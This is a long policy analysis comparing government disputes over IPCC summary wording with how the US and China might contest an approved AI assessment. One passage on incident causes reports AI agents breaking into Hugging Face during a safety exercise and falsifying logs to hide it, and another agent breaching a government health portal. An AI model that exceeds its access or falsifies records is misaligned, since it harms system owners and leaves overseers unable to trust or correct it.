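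The objection to the categories was fair, but deletion was a poor response. If income groups gave a one-sided picture, the summary could have shown the same emissions by income, region and Annex I status, alongside cumulative and per-person figures. This would have shown readers how much the comparison depended on the grouping, and China's written comment had asked for something similar. After the deletion, people who read only the summary could no longer see the comparison.

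### The mitigation session of 2022

Governments approved the next mitigation summary online between 21 March and 4 April 2022. *Summary of the 56th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Davenport and colleagues, 2022), the Bulletin's report on the session, contains some of the best evidence that text on mitigation is harder to approve. Halfway through the scheduled time, delegates had approved 3% of the text, compared with 22% of the previous physical science summary and 10% of the impacts summary at the same stage. Part of the difference may come from a new procedure, in which the co-chairs had delegates discuss the text by theme before approving any of it line by line. Even so, less than 20% was complete with one day left, and the session ran two and a half days over.

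Disagreement over past emissions was one source of delay. India, supported by China, complained that the draft left out information on emissions before 1990 and that other governments were pressing the IPCC not to distinguish between developed and developing countries. India also wanted cumulative carbon dioxide emissions divided into those before and after 1990. After discussions in a contact group and a huddle, the summary included figures for both periods, with about 58% of emissions since 1850 occurring by 1989 and about 42% between 1990 and 2019.

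The two percentages support different arguments, so a summary with only one of them would have favoured one side. Most of the emissions (58%) came before 1990, when the countries that industrialised early dominated. But that period lasted 140 years, while the other 42% came in only 30, so average annual emissions were more than three times as high in the later period.

China also corrected the draft's claim that emissions had risen more between 2010 and 2019 than in any other decade "in human history", pointing out that the records began only in 1970. The approved text says "on record". In a footnote on the total carbon budget, which counts both past and future emissions, China asked for exact percentages for the chances of limiting warming to 1.5°C and 2°C, so it did not always want fewer numbers.

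The longest dispute in this part of the summary was over a paragraph comparing the emissions of developed, least developed and other countries. A contact group agreed to replace these categories with the regions the UN uses for its statistics. When the text returned to plenary, Bolivia objected because it had not been in the contact group, and asked to go back to "developed" and "developing". India, South Africa, Ecuador, Egypt and China supported Bolivia, and Saudi Arabia and Brazil also preferred the old categories.

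The United States did not want the summary to group major emitters with countries that emitted little. It noted that the UN's statistical standard no longer used the labels "developed" and "developing". Jim Skea, who co-chaired the session, explained that the standard had still included them in October 2021, when the authors stopped collecting new literature. France, Germany, Norway, Chile and others defended the authors' regions, saying they were a way to organise research and had no bearing on the negotiations.

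After conferring, the authors proposed to drop the regional figures and say that emissions varied between regions, over time and "over different stages of development". China, Britain, France, Saudi Arabia and others accepted this, but India and Ecuador pressed for a direct comparison of developed and developing countries. They settled for the words "as in Figure SPM.2", which referred readers to a chart of regional differences.

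The result was better than in Berlin. The sentence became vaguer, but the chart stayed in the summary and the text referred readers to it. The rewritten section also included a paragraph on regional differences in past emissions. This outcome may have been easier to reach because the Paris Agreement was already in force, although governments were still arguing about how to share the work under it.

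### The 2035 figures at Interlaken

The 2023 session in Interlaken, Switzerland, dealt with a summary of findings that governments had mostly approved already. One paragraph described the emission cuts in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Tanzania said the paragraph had too many numbers and proposed moving them to a footnote. China, India and Saudi Arabia agreed. Norway, the United States, Britain, Luxembourg, Finland and Australia opposed this. Belgium suggested a table, which Finland and the United States supported.

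After informal talks, the figures for 2035 were in a footnote. China then asked to delete them, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records no other government in support. Norway, the United States, Britain and France objected. Countries were due to submit new climate pledges in 2025, many with targets for 2035, so a global figure for 2035 would give critics something to compare the pledges with.

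After a second huddle, China proposed putting all the numbers and dates from the original paragraph in a table directly below it. The authors agreed, and the plenary approved the new version on Sunday morning, two days after the session should have ended. The table lists median cuts by 2035, compared with 2019, of 60% for all greenhouse gases and 65% for carbon dioxide. The figures China had tried to remove from a footnote therefore ended up in the main body of the summary. That December, the climate summit's decision on the global stocktake repeated the 60% figure.

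The huddle's discussions are not on record, so China's reasons for changing its position are uncertain. The table has advantages for a government wary of a 2035 target. It shows the range of results across scenarios and lists 2035 alongside other years, so the figures look more like model results than a recommendation. The figures are also global and do not specify how much each country should contribute. China may simply have concluded that deletion would fail and that a table was better than a sentence people could quote on its own.

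China took part in several other disputes over emissions that week. With India, Saudi Arabia and others, it wanted the summary to keep both the 58% and the 42% figures from the previous year, while New Zealand, the United States and Australia stressed the growth since 1990. The authors confirmed that both figures were accurate, and the summary included both. China also asked for text on how emissions growth had changed, and the authors added that emissions grew by 1.3% a year from 2010 to 2019, compared with 2.1% a year in the previous decade. This comparison makes recent trends look better, but it is useful information that the draft had lacked.

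France proposed adding a figure showing the chain of causes from emissions to warming. At least 14 other governments supported it, but Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it. India suggested also adding a figure on past and regional emissions, but a huddle could not agree, and France's figure was left out.

### How China compares with other governments

Other governments also protected their interests in these sessions. The United States opposed adding information on developed countries' emissions to a sentence on the low emissions of the poorest countries and small islands. It also objected to Kenya's request to restore a statement that the richest individuals contribute disproportionately to emissions, arguing that governments had agreed the wording the year before. In 2022, it had been one of the main opponents of the labels "developed" and "developing". It favoured measures that drew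 attention to today's large emitters, much as China favoured measures that drew attention to past ones.

Saudi Arabia was more concerned with fossil fuels. By Hughes's count, it asked seven times in the 2022 session to add "unabated" to text on emission cuts, which would leave room for fossil fuels if industry captures the carbon dioxide. In Interlaken, it strongly opposed a sentence saying that solar and wind power were now cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions. It also warned that it would ask for similar text on renewable energy if the summary discussed obstacles to removing carbon dioxide from the air.

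India pressed the case on past emissions harder than China did. In 2022, it announced a formal reservation about a figure on the growth of emissions since 1990. In Interlaken, it tried to delete a statement that carbon dioxide concentrations were higher than at any time in at least two million years, arguing that it gave policymakers nothing to act on. Many governments objected, and the statement stayed.

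Norway mostly defended the authors' text and asked for more detail, including on the limits of carbon removal. However, it joined India in warning that extra temperature figures would overload a paragraph, and it suggested rounding some numbers. This request was about readability and would not have removed a finding, so it is only weakly comparable to China's attempt to delete the 2035 figures.

China was usually one of several states asking for more on past emissions, often led by Brazil or India. It was more isolated over future limits. No other government is on record as supporting its request for a lower evidence rating in Bangkok or its deletion request in Interlaken. China was also willing to settle. It supplied the wording for the footnote in Bangkok, accepted the compromise on country groups in 2022 before India did, and proposed the table in Interlaken. These are only a few cases,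 and the plenary record can be misleading, as the dispute over the timetable in Hangzhou later showed.

| Session and disputed text | China's position | Others on its side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok 2007: growth in emissions since 1970 | Add earlier data | Cuba, Brazil, Britain | Data not added; text on concentrations since pre-industrial times |
| Bangkok 2007: "past emissions" in a heading on long-term cuts | Sympathised with adding it | Brazil, Argentina, India | Footnote in China's wording |
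| Bangkok 2007: "much evidence" on the cost of strict limits | Lower the rating | None recorded | "Medium" evidence |
| Bangkok 2007: temperatures for each stabilisation level | Questioned including them | None recorded | Kept |
| Berlin 2014: emissions by income group | Asked in writing for cumulative and per-person figures; position in the contact group unknown | Not named | Figures and text deleted |
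| Online 2022: largest rise in emissions "in human history" | Records began in 1970 | None recorded | "On record" |
| Online 2022: UN regions in place of "developed" and "developing" | Restore the old categories | Bolivia, India, South Africa, Ecuador, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Brazil | General sentence that refers to a chart |
| Interlaken 2023: cumulative emissions | Include 1850–1989 as well as 1990–2019 | India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico | Both periods included |
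| Interlaken 2023: figure on how emissions cause warming | Leave it out | Saudi Arabia, India | Not added |
| Interlaken 2023: emission cuts by 2035 | Delete the footnote, then put all the numbers in a table | None recorded for deletion | 60% and 65% in a table in the main text |

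## What governments would contest in an AI summary they had to approve

The predictions below are based on the IPCC record and on what the US and Chinese governments have said about AI. They assume that an AI summary would be subject to the IPCC's rules on consensus and the author check, and that both countries' present governments would take part.

One subject in the table needs a definition. An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

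| Subject | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The US, and less certainly China, ask for a less absolute claim, and a weaker sentence survives | Both accept the authors' strongest wording, or either asks for more |
| Causes of incidents | The government whose company built the system asks to remove the company's name and narrow the cause | That government accepts both the name and the full account |
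| National computing power | China objects to a sentence that ranks countries, and the names move to a chart | The names and percentages stay in the sentence, or the chart goes too |
| Open-weight models | China opposes any sentence that lists only risks, and governments add the benefits | China accepts a warning on its own |
| Access to chips and technology | China wants text on restrictions, the US refuses, and governments delete it | The US accepts a finding on the effects of its export controls |
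| Military uses | The summary leaves them out, and governments argue over the mandate instead | Governments let the authors assess them |

The predictions about chips and military uses are the most reliable because they rest on established policies and an existing mandate. The prediction about incidents is the least reliable because it depends on whose company is involved.

### A sentence about control

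The July 2026 report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the problem of control in two ways, neither with a confidence level. Its executive summary states that "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking," while a later chapter calls such methods "underdeveloped". The first wording means no reliable method exists, but the second could mean that methods exist and need more work.

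A delegation that preferred the weaker wording could therefore quote the report, so the author check would not help much. The authors would still have a good argument for the stronger wording, because another chapter says current oversight mechanisms cannot adequately manage the risk.

The US would probably be the first to object to a finding that nobody has a reliable way to control the most autonomous systems, because it is an obvious argument for global AI rules. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). American delegates could also point out that companies may have methods they have not published.

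China's position is harder to predict. In the IPCC sessions of 2007 and 2013 it never asked for a higher confidence level, and its companies build advanced systems. But Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. China could still dispute a finding that such control is lacking, or it might welcome the finding if most of the evidence concerned American systems.

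The table compares the panel's two wordings with two invented ones:

| Wording | What it claims | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable methods "are lacking" | No reliable method exists | The US: too absolute |
| Such methods remain "underdeveloped" | Methods are immature | States without leading developers: understates the problem |
| No published test has shown that current methods can reliably control highly autonomous AI systems | Public evidence of reliable control is missing | Hard to dispute without publishing such a test |
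| Highly autonomous AI systems should remain under human control | Nothing about present methods | Authors: a recommendation, not a finding |

The third wording is the most likely to be approved with its content intact. It allows that a company may have solved the problem privately, but a government that wanted to remove it would have to explain why no evidence was public. The authors would first have to confirm that the statement was true.

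The fourth is the most worrying because officials from both countries have endorsed human control. Tired delegates could agree on it quickly, and the summary would then state an aim instead of a finding.

### The 75% and 15% shares

The panel also compares national computing power. According to its executive summary, the US accounts for 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for 15%. The underlying chapter is worded more carefully, referring to the 500 "largest-known" clusters in 2025 and to where they are located. A chart caption makes a broader claim than either, that the US hosts close to 75% of *global* AI computing capacity.

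China could fairly ask the authors to restore "known". Suppose, for illustration, that China had twice as much computing power as the dataset shows and the other figures were right. Its share would rise from 15% to 26%, and the American share would fall to 65%. China might raise this problem without offering to supply the missing data, because the data would make it look more powerful.

The location of a cluster also does not show who uses it. Global Times reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rule would have little purpose if companies could not use chips abroad.

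These objections would improve the sentence. Others would concern the choice of measure, as in the disputes over past emissions. Dividing the shares by approximate 2025 populations gives a rather different picture:

| Measure | US | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Share of population | 4% | 17% | 79% |
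| Computing power per person (world average = 1) | 18 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The US has five times as much computing power as China in total, but about 20 times as much per person. China asked for per-person figures on emissions and could ask for them again here, since its computing power per person is slightly below the world average. Yet China also has about seven times as much per person as the world outside the US and China. India and smaller developing countries would have reason to prefer a third true statement, that the US and China together have 90% of the total.

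The US might like the 75% figure as evidence of its lead, but it would probably dislike the surrounding text, where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture" and undermine democratic accountability. The US and China could then agree to weaken the passage for different reasons.

Governments could accept a sentence such as "In 2025, most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters was in a few countries, as shown in the chart." The sentence leaves out the percentages, but readers could still find them in the chart. Governments reached a similar compromise on regional emissions in 2022.

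### What caused an incident

Some AI incidents already have several competing descriptions. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, describes nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrating Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsifying logs to hide it. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

A summary could describe the Hugging Face incident as a poorly isolated test, a company's failure to supervise its agents, or agents evading human control. All three could be partly true. The US would probably prefer the first, because it suggests a specific fix and has the fewest implications for other systems. Australia would have reason to want its own case included. China would have no obvious reason to protect an American company, but it might oppose naming companies at all if it expected a Chinese one to be named later.

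The US could also fairly complain that the evidence might make a country with more open companies or a freer press look more dangerous than it is. Until companies everywhere have similar duties to report serious incidents, authors will mostly know about those that someone chose to disclose. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then need to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

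Governments could probably approve a sentence such as "AI agents under test have gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems". It leaves out the company's name and why the agents did it, so governments would have removed the information most useful for preventing another incident.

The cause of global warming became harder to dispute as independent evidence accumulated. An AI incident may leave only one set of logs, held by the company that caused it, which would make an early dispute about the cause harder for outside authors to settle.

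### Open-weight models

The panel's report gives a balanced account of open-weight models. Users can keep sensitive data at home, adapt a model to local needs and rely on it without fearing that the developer will withdraw access. But the developer cannot monitor misuse or take back a released model, and others can remove its safeguards. The report's comparison table rates developers' ability to reduce misuse of such models as "almost none".

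China would probably oppose a summary that kept the warning and left out the benefits. The report credits Chinese developers with a powerful contribution to the field, naming the Qwen and DeepSeek models. Quartz (2026) reports that Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July. China would also have allies, since the report describes open-weight development in France's region, India, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, so the threat of a footnote naming one dissenting country would be weak.

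This prediction could soon be out of date. Quartz also reports that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to their most capable models, while the US was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese ones. If China adopted such curbs, it would have less reason to resist a warning. The US might then ask for a stronger one, partly to justify restrictions on a competitor.

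Governments would most likely agree on "Open-weight models widen access and allow local adaptation, but developers cannot withdraw them or monitor their misuse." This would be a good result, because a government can be right that a sentence is one-sided even when its motive is to protect its companies.

### Access to chips and technology

The US and China have less room for agreement on chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rules on remote access. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the two leaders met.

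The panel's report says that wider access to computing power would reduce dependency and "mitigate the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". The passage names no government, but American delegates would recognise that it implies the United States. They would probably ask to delete it on the grounds that it is policy advice. China could ask for an explicit reference to export controls, with support from developing countries that want more access.

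Scientists could measure the effects of the controls without judging whether the controls are justified, as with national climate policies. The US would still have reason to resist, since even a neutral estimate could help China argue that the controls were harmful or ineffective.

Governments would find it easy to approve "Access to advanced computing remains uneven" because the sentence omits the reason. They could also delete the topic without leaving an obvious gap in the summary, much as they deleted the comparison between human activity and the sun in 2007.

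A place name could also cause a dispute. The panel's list of dominant suppliers places the chip manufacturer TSMC in "East Asia" and does not mention Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The panel may have been avoiding a dispute, but it also places the Dutch company ASML in "Europe", so the choice could just be the style of the list.

### Military uses

Governments have already kept military AI out of the UN panel's work. The General Assembly resolution that established the panel limits it to non-military matters. The panel interprets this limit as excluding risks from the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where they concern the military domain.

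In a government-approved assessment with the same mandate, a delegation could object that autonomous weapons were out of scope without disputing the evidence on them, and the authors would have to agree. Findings about capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as detecting weaknesses in software, would be harder to classify, and a delegation could try to stretch the exclusion to cover them.

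The US and China discuss military AI privately. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to allow autonomous systems to take major military actions. The account it cites from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentions only keeping AI under human control, not military decisions. The two governments may have agreed on more than China chose to publish, or Bessent may have overstated the agreement. Either would make it difficult for them to agree on a joint public sentence.

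### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Climate negotiators work under a treaty that gives developed and developing countries different obligations. AI has no such treaty, so country groups should be less contentious, because a country's group does not yet affect what it has to do. That could change if governments expected a summary to shape a future treaty. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that are not engaged in major AI governance discussions. These countries could use an approval session to ask for access and funding.

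The summary's text would tend to be weaker because companies own the evidence. The panel notes that governments mainly receive the safety test results that developers choose to share, apart from some disclosures required by law. If an American or Chinese delegate said that newer internal tests contradicted a finding, the authors might have no way to check. They could refuse to consider unpublished evidence, but the refusal would be less persuasive because everyone would know that the public evidence was incomplete.

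Because AI progresses quickly, a delay before approval would give governments more grounds to contest findings. For the 2022 mitigation report, authors stopped collecting literature about six months before governments approved the summary. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in six months. A delegation could truthfully call almost any figure outdated and ask for a vague phrase such as "rapid progress" instead. But AI assessments can appear every year, so a finding that governments deleted could return much sooner than in a climate report.

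The US and China both build the systems that the summary would assess. As large emitters, they also had a stake in the IPCC summaries, but in 2007 the US mostly defended the authors' confidence levels against China. On AI, the two could both oppose a claim that their companies' systems were unsafe, and together they would be very hard to isolate.

Governments would also have some interest in approving warnings. Each has reason to worry about accidents in the other's systems, and a shared warning could help both. This interest is more likely to keep a general statement about danger in the summary than one that identifies a company or a cause.

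### What governments have signed

The declarations from international AI summits give a rough check, since governments did have to agree on their wording:

| Text | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that advanced AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that substantial risks "may" arise from unintended problems of control. This supports the prediction that governments can agree on a sentence about control if it describes a possibility. It is weaker evidence on whether they would agree to a sentence saying that reliable methods of control do not exist.

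Britain and the US both refused to sign the Paris statement. Britain said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at the same summit. The Paris statement emphasized inclusion and sustainability more than the Bletchley text had. The New Delhi declaration, which both the US and China accepted, relied on voluntary initiatives.

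China's record is less cooperative if the 2024 Seoul summit is included. China took part in the ministerial meeting there but did not sign the statement, which called for work on thresholds for severe AI risks, including the ability to evade human oversight. China had signed the general warning at Bletchley and may have been less comfortable with steps towards acting on it, although its refusal to sign in Seoul does not establish the reason.

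The published declarations do not show which government removed a sentence, so they cannot confirm predictions about who would object to what. A declaration is also easier to issue than an IPCC summary. When the US refused to sign in Paris, the other governments could publish the statement without it, but the same refusal in an IPCC session could have prevented approval.

The Shenzhen summit of November 2026 is a closer match, because the US and China both helped produce a text for 21 economies. Observers had expected China, as host, to promote AI regulation. The final text only praised efforts to "advance discussions", according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). It was called the "Shenzhen Vision", not a joint declaration. This is only modest evidence that seeking agreement between the US and China produces text about process rather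 than substance, because an economic forum is not a scientific assessment.

### Two names for one dialogue

The US and China use different names for their talks on AI. In May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) used the similarly plain term "dialogues".

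A few days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House also said Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting in November still used "artificial intelligence", so the leaders may have agreed only that Washington would use the new term.

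The difference has not stopped practical work. In November, Bessent said that the US expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The governments are also setting up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. They can continue bilateral talks while using different names, but they would have to agree on one name to approve a summary.

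Governments would probably agree on "artificial intelligence", because the UN already uses it. The authors could reject "superintelligence" as a name for every AI system, because it usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, a claim the chapters would not support. A footnote recording the American term might settle the dispute.

### The summary that governments did not approve

The UN Environment Programme scheduled a meeting in Nairobi from 27 to 31 October 2025 for governments to approve the summary of its seventh *Global Environment Outlook*, according to its event page. The governments could not reach consensus (Taipei Times, 2025). The full report came out that December without a summary for policymakers, the first in the series to lack one since it began in 1997.

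The Taipei Times says Saudi Arabia and the US opposed wording on phasing out fossil fuels. e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*, which cites the New York Times, also names Russia and Iran and says the US had not attended earlier meetings. According to SDG News, participants described the US role as decisive and said its objections also covered biodiversity and plastic pollution. None of these accounts names China as an objector.

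The two accounts differ slightly on how the session ended. e-mc2.gr says that the scientists would not change their findings, while SDG News says that negotiators dropped the summary rather than renegotiate its language, and both could be true. These are press accounts, based partly on what participants said afterwards, so they are good evidence that the approval failed but weaker evidence of who was most responsible.

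The objections continued after the report appeared. At the UN Environment Assembly in December, delegates left it out of a decision on the programme's strategy because they could not agree on how to mention it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). The ministers' declaration did welcome the report's launch.

This case reveals a weakness in all six predictions, which assume that every government wants a summary enough to compromise. A government content with no summary can refuse every version, and the authors must then either give in or publish the chapters alone. Several IPCC sessions came close to this, but the participants usually wanted the summary published.

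### Whether Washington would be the harder party

Under the present administration, the US looks more likely than China to reject an AI summary as a whole. It refused to sign the Paris statement, opposed global AI rules in Shenzhen and reportedly helped block the environmental summary. China has more often kept negotiating over particular words. It also has an interest in being seen to support international cooperation on AI, and a public refusal would damage that image.

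China could still be harder to satisfy on individual sentences. It has reasons to contest comparisons of computing power, warnings about open models and any mention of Taiwan, and its IPCC delegation has long argued over such details. The US would have similar reasons to contest findings on control, export controls and concentration.

American policy has also changed more between governments. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley declaration. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement 15 months later, but then accepted the New Delhi text. Washington might therefore accept a summary with cautious findings and no call for regulation. The judgement that Washington would be harder to satisfy would be wrong if the US accepted such a text and China blocked it over one sentence.

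## How AI assessments without government approval settle their text

Governments asked for both international AI assessments, but they do not approve the wording of either. The chair has the final say over the International AI Safety Report, and the UN AI panel's 40 members have the final say over their own report. Governments can still influence the text earlier, as they do at the IPCC, by setting the mandate, choosing people and paying for the work.

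### The chair's final say

The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the first International AI Safety Report. According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release from the chair's office, it also commissioned the 2026 edition. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the drafting rules. They contain nothing like line-by-line approval, although a UK government press release said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them.

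The rules give the chair final authority over the report's scope, the choice of writers and the content, "including wording in the final version". Each country that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the advisers to a consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides. The advisers then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

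An adviser cannot block a sentence as an IPCC delegate can, and can insist on a footnote at most. An adviser who wanted "very likely" lowered to "likely" would have to persuade the chair and could not win by prolonging the negotiation.

These rules covered only the first report, and they called for a review before any later one. The British government still presented them in July 2025 alongside its plans for the second report, so they probably remained the basis for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement consistent with them, in which the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only" and the chair and writers jointly had full discretion over the content. The October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), and the November update (Bengio and colleagues) describe the panel's role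 in the same words.

For the 2026 edition, outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and the government nominees. The 18 companies thanked as reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so developers of the assessed systems could comment at the same stage as the nominees. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate".

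Some nominees are officials and others are academics. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists Canada's chief science adviser, France's national coordinator for AI and a member of the EU's AI Office. China's nominee was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who is also listed as an author in the 2026 edition. An official seems more likely than an academic to pass on a government's view, but affiliation alone does not show what a nominee asked for.

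Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026) report nominees from 29 countries in their abstract, one fewer than in the 2025 updates. The list includes China but not the United States, although a UK government press release had named both among the countries that mandated the report.

### How the report handles disagreement

The 2024 rules also cover disagreement among experts in general. Reports should state where experts agree, and explain where and why they do not.

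Bengio and colleagues, for example, consider it plausible that in the years to 2030 AI progress will slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They give no probabilities here, so there is no likelihood term to contest, but policymakers learn less than they would from an IPCC-style statement that one of these paths is "likely". The edition does draw on new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, partly to make the range of outcomes more specific.

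The rules also let the chair decide what to leave out. The 2025 report had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. Bengio writes in the foreword that this followed "extensive consultation" but does not say with whom. His reasons are that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's broader one. At the IPCC, governments would have had to agree to such a change when they settled the outline.

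### The wording that governments did negotiate

Governments negotiated the wording of the UN AI panel's mandate, with Spain and Costa Rica leading the talks. In a June 2025 draft posted by the UN (2025), the panel's task was to issue "scientific assessments". The next UN draft made these "evidence-based" and required "balanced geographic representation". The exclusion of military AI also became more explicit, and by the UN draft of 17 July it applied to the panel's own activities. The drafts do not show which governments asked for these changes.

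According to *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a March draft proposed an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the General Assembly and a second body of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. Morse and her colleagues, all linked to Oxford University, suggested replacing the advisory committee with a council of 40 governments that would approve the annual report.

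This council could have changed the experts' wording by a two-thirds majority (27 votes), whereas the IPCC needs consensus. A lone objector could only have added a footnote. The researchers argued that an annual report on a fast-moving subject needed a quicker procedure than the IPCC's.

The plan would have protected the text from one stubborn government but not from a large bloc. If council seats had been allocated in proportion to UN membership, the Group of 77, with its 134 developing countries, would have held about 28 of the 40. Voting together, they could have rewritten any sentence without other members' support. The plan reserved some seats for each region and favoured including the leading AI countries, which might have changed this balance.

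Governments did not adopt the plan. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created one panel of 40 experts and gave governments no role in approving its reports. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, according to the UN's library record.

Under the resolution, the panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others. Its co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The resolution does not require the panel to show governments a draft.

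The panel therefore has to judge for itself whether a sentence prescribes policy. In an IPCC session, a delegate can object that a sentence is policy advice, as Brazil did in Bangkok in 2007. The panel's July 2026 report contains sentences that might have drawn this objection. A passage on languages and cultures that AI systems serve badly includes the words "Proactive investment is needed". The report also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. A UN office coordinates the panel's secretariat, so a critic could suspect institutional self-interest, but the members may equally have concluded that only the UN includes every country.

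### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and Guterres recommended 40. The resolution required him to consider governments' nominations and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, but a link to a government or company did not disqualify them. Morse and colleagues had wanted to exclude people with direct ties to either.

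On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2. The US and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the UN press release, the US had requested the recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Inquirer reports that the American delegate also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

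Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject one person without rejecting the other 39. This gives the Secretary-General more influence over individual places than any single government has. He may have left out people whom many governments would have opposed, but the record of the vote contains no evidence of this. The US could not stop the panel from starting work, and the panel has two American and two Chinese members.

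China did not oppose the list, and it asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". It also wanted the panel's methods and reports to reflect countries at different stages of development. The July report has a section on countries' capacity to influence AI development. But the founding resolution had already linked the panel's work to capacity-building, and Iran made a similar appeal at the same meeting, so China's request may have had no effect on the section.

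### What "broad consensus" means

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the text of its report as "a broad consensus among its members" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters in July that it had deliberately been cautious and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National. Neither the report nor Ressa's reported remarks give a threshold for consensus.

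A panel that can overrule a few dissenters will keep much more of its text than one that needs everybody to agree. If each of the 40 members independently had a 98% chance of accepting any given sentence, all 40 would accept about 45% of the sentences, while at least 36 would accept 99.9%. Real members discuss their objections and influence each other, so these figures are only a rough guide.

At the February meeting, Britain urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish these procedures. The July report's account of its preparation records three days of in-person meetings and over 60 virtual meetings, all within about three months, but does not explain how the members settled disagreements.

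The panel presents the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts". The IPCC, by contrast, sends drafts to outside experts and governments before publication. Leaving wider consultation until afterwards let the panel publish before the July Dialogue, but outside specialists had less opportunity to catch mistakes beforehand.

The report is fairly open about what its members do not know. It names seven areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

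- whether productivity gains in individual tasks will add up across the economy
- how AI will affect jobs
- how far AI helps non-state actors misuse chemical and biological technology
- the environmental cost over the whole life of AI systems
- the full effects of the global supply chain
- whether rules and other governance instruments work in practice
- the long-term effects on individuals and societies

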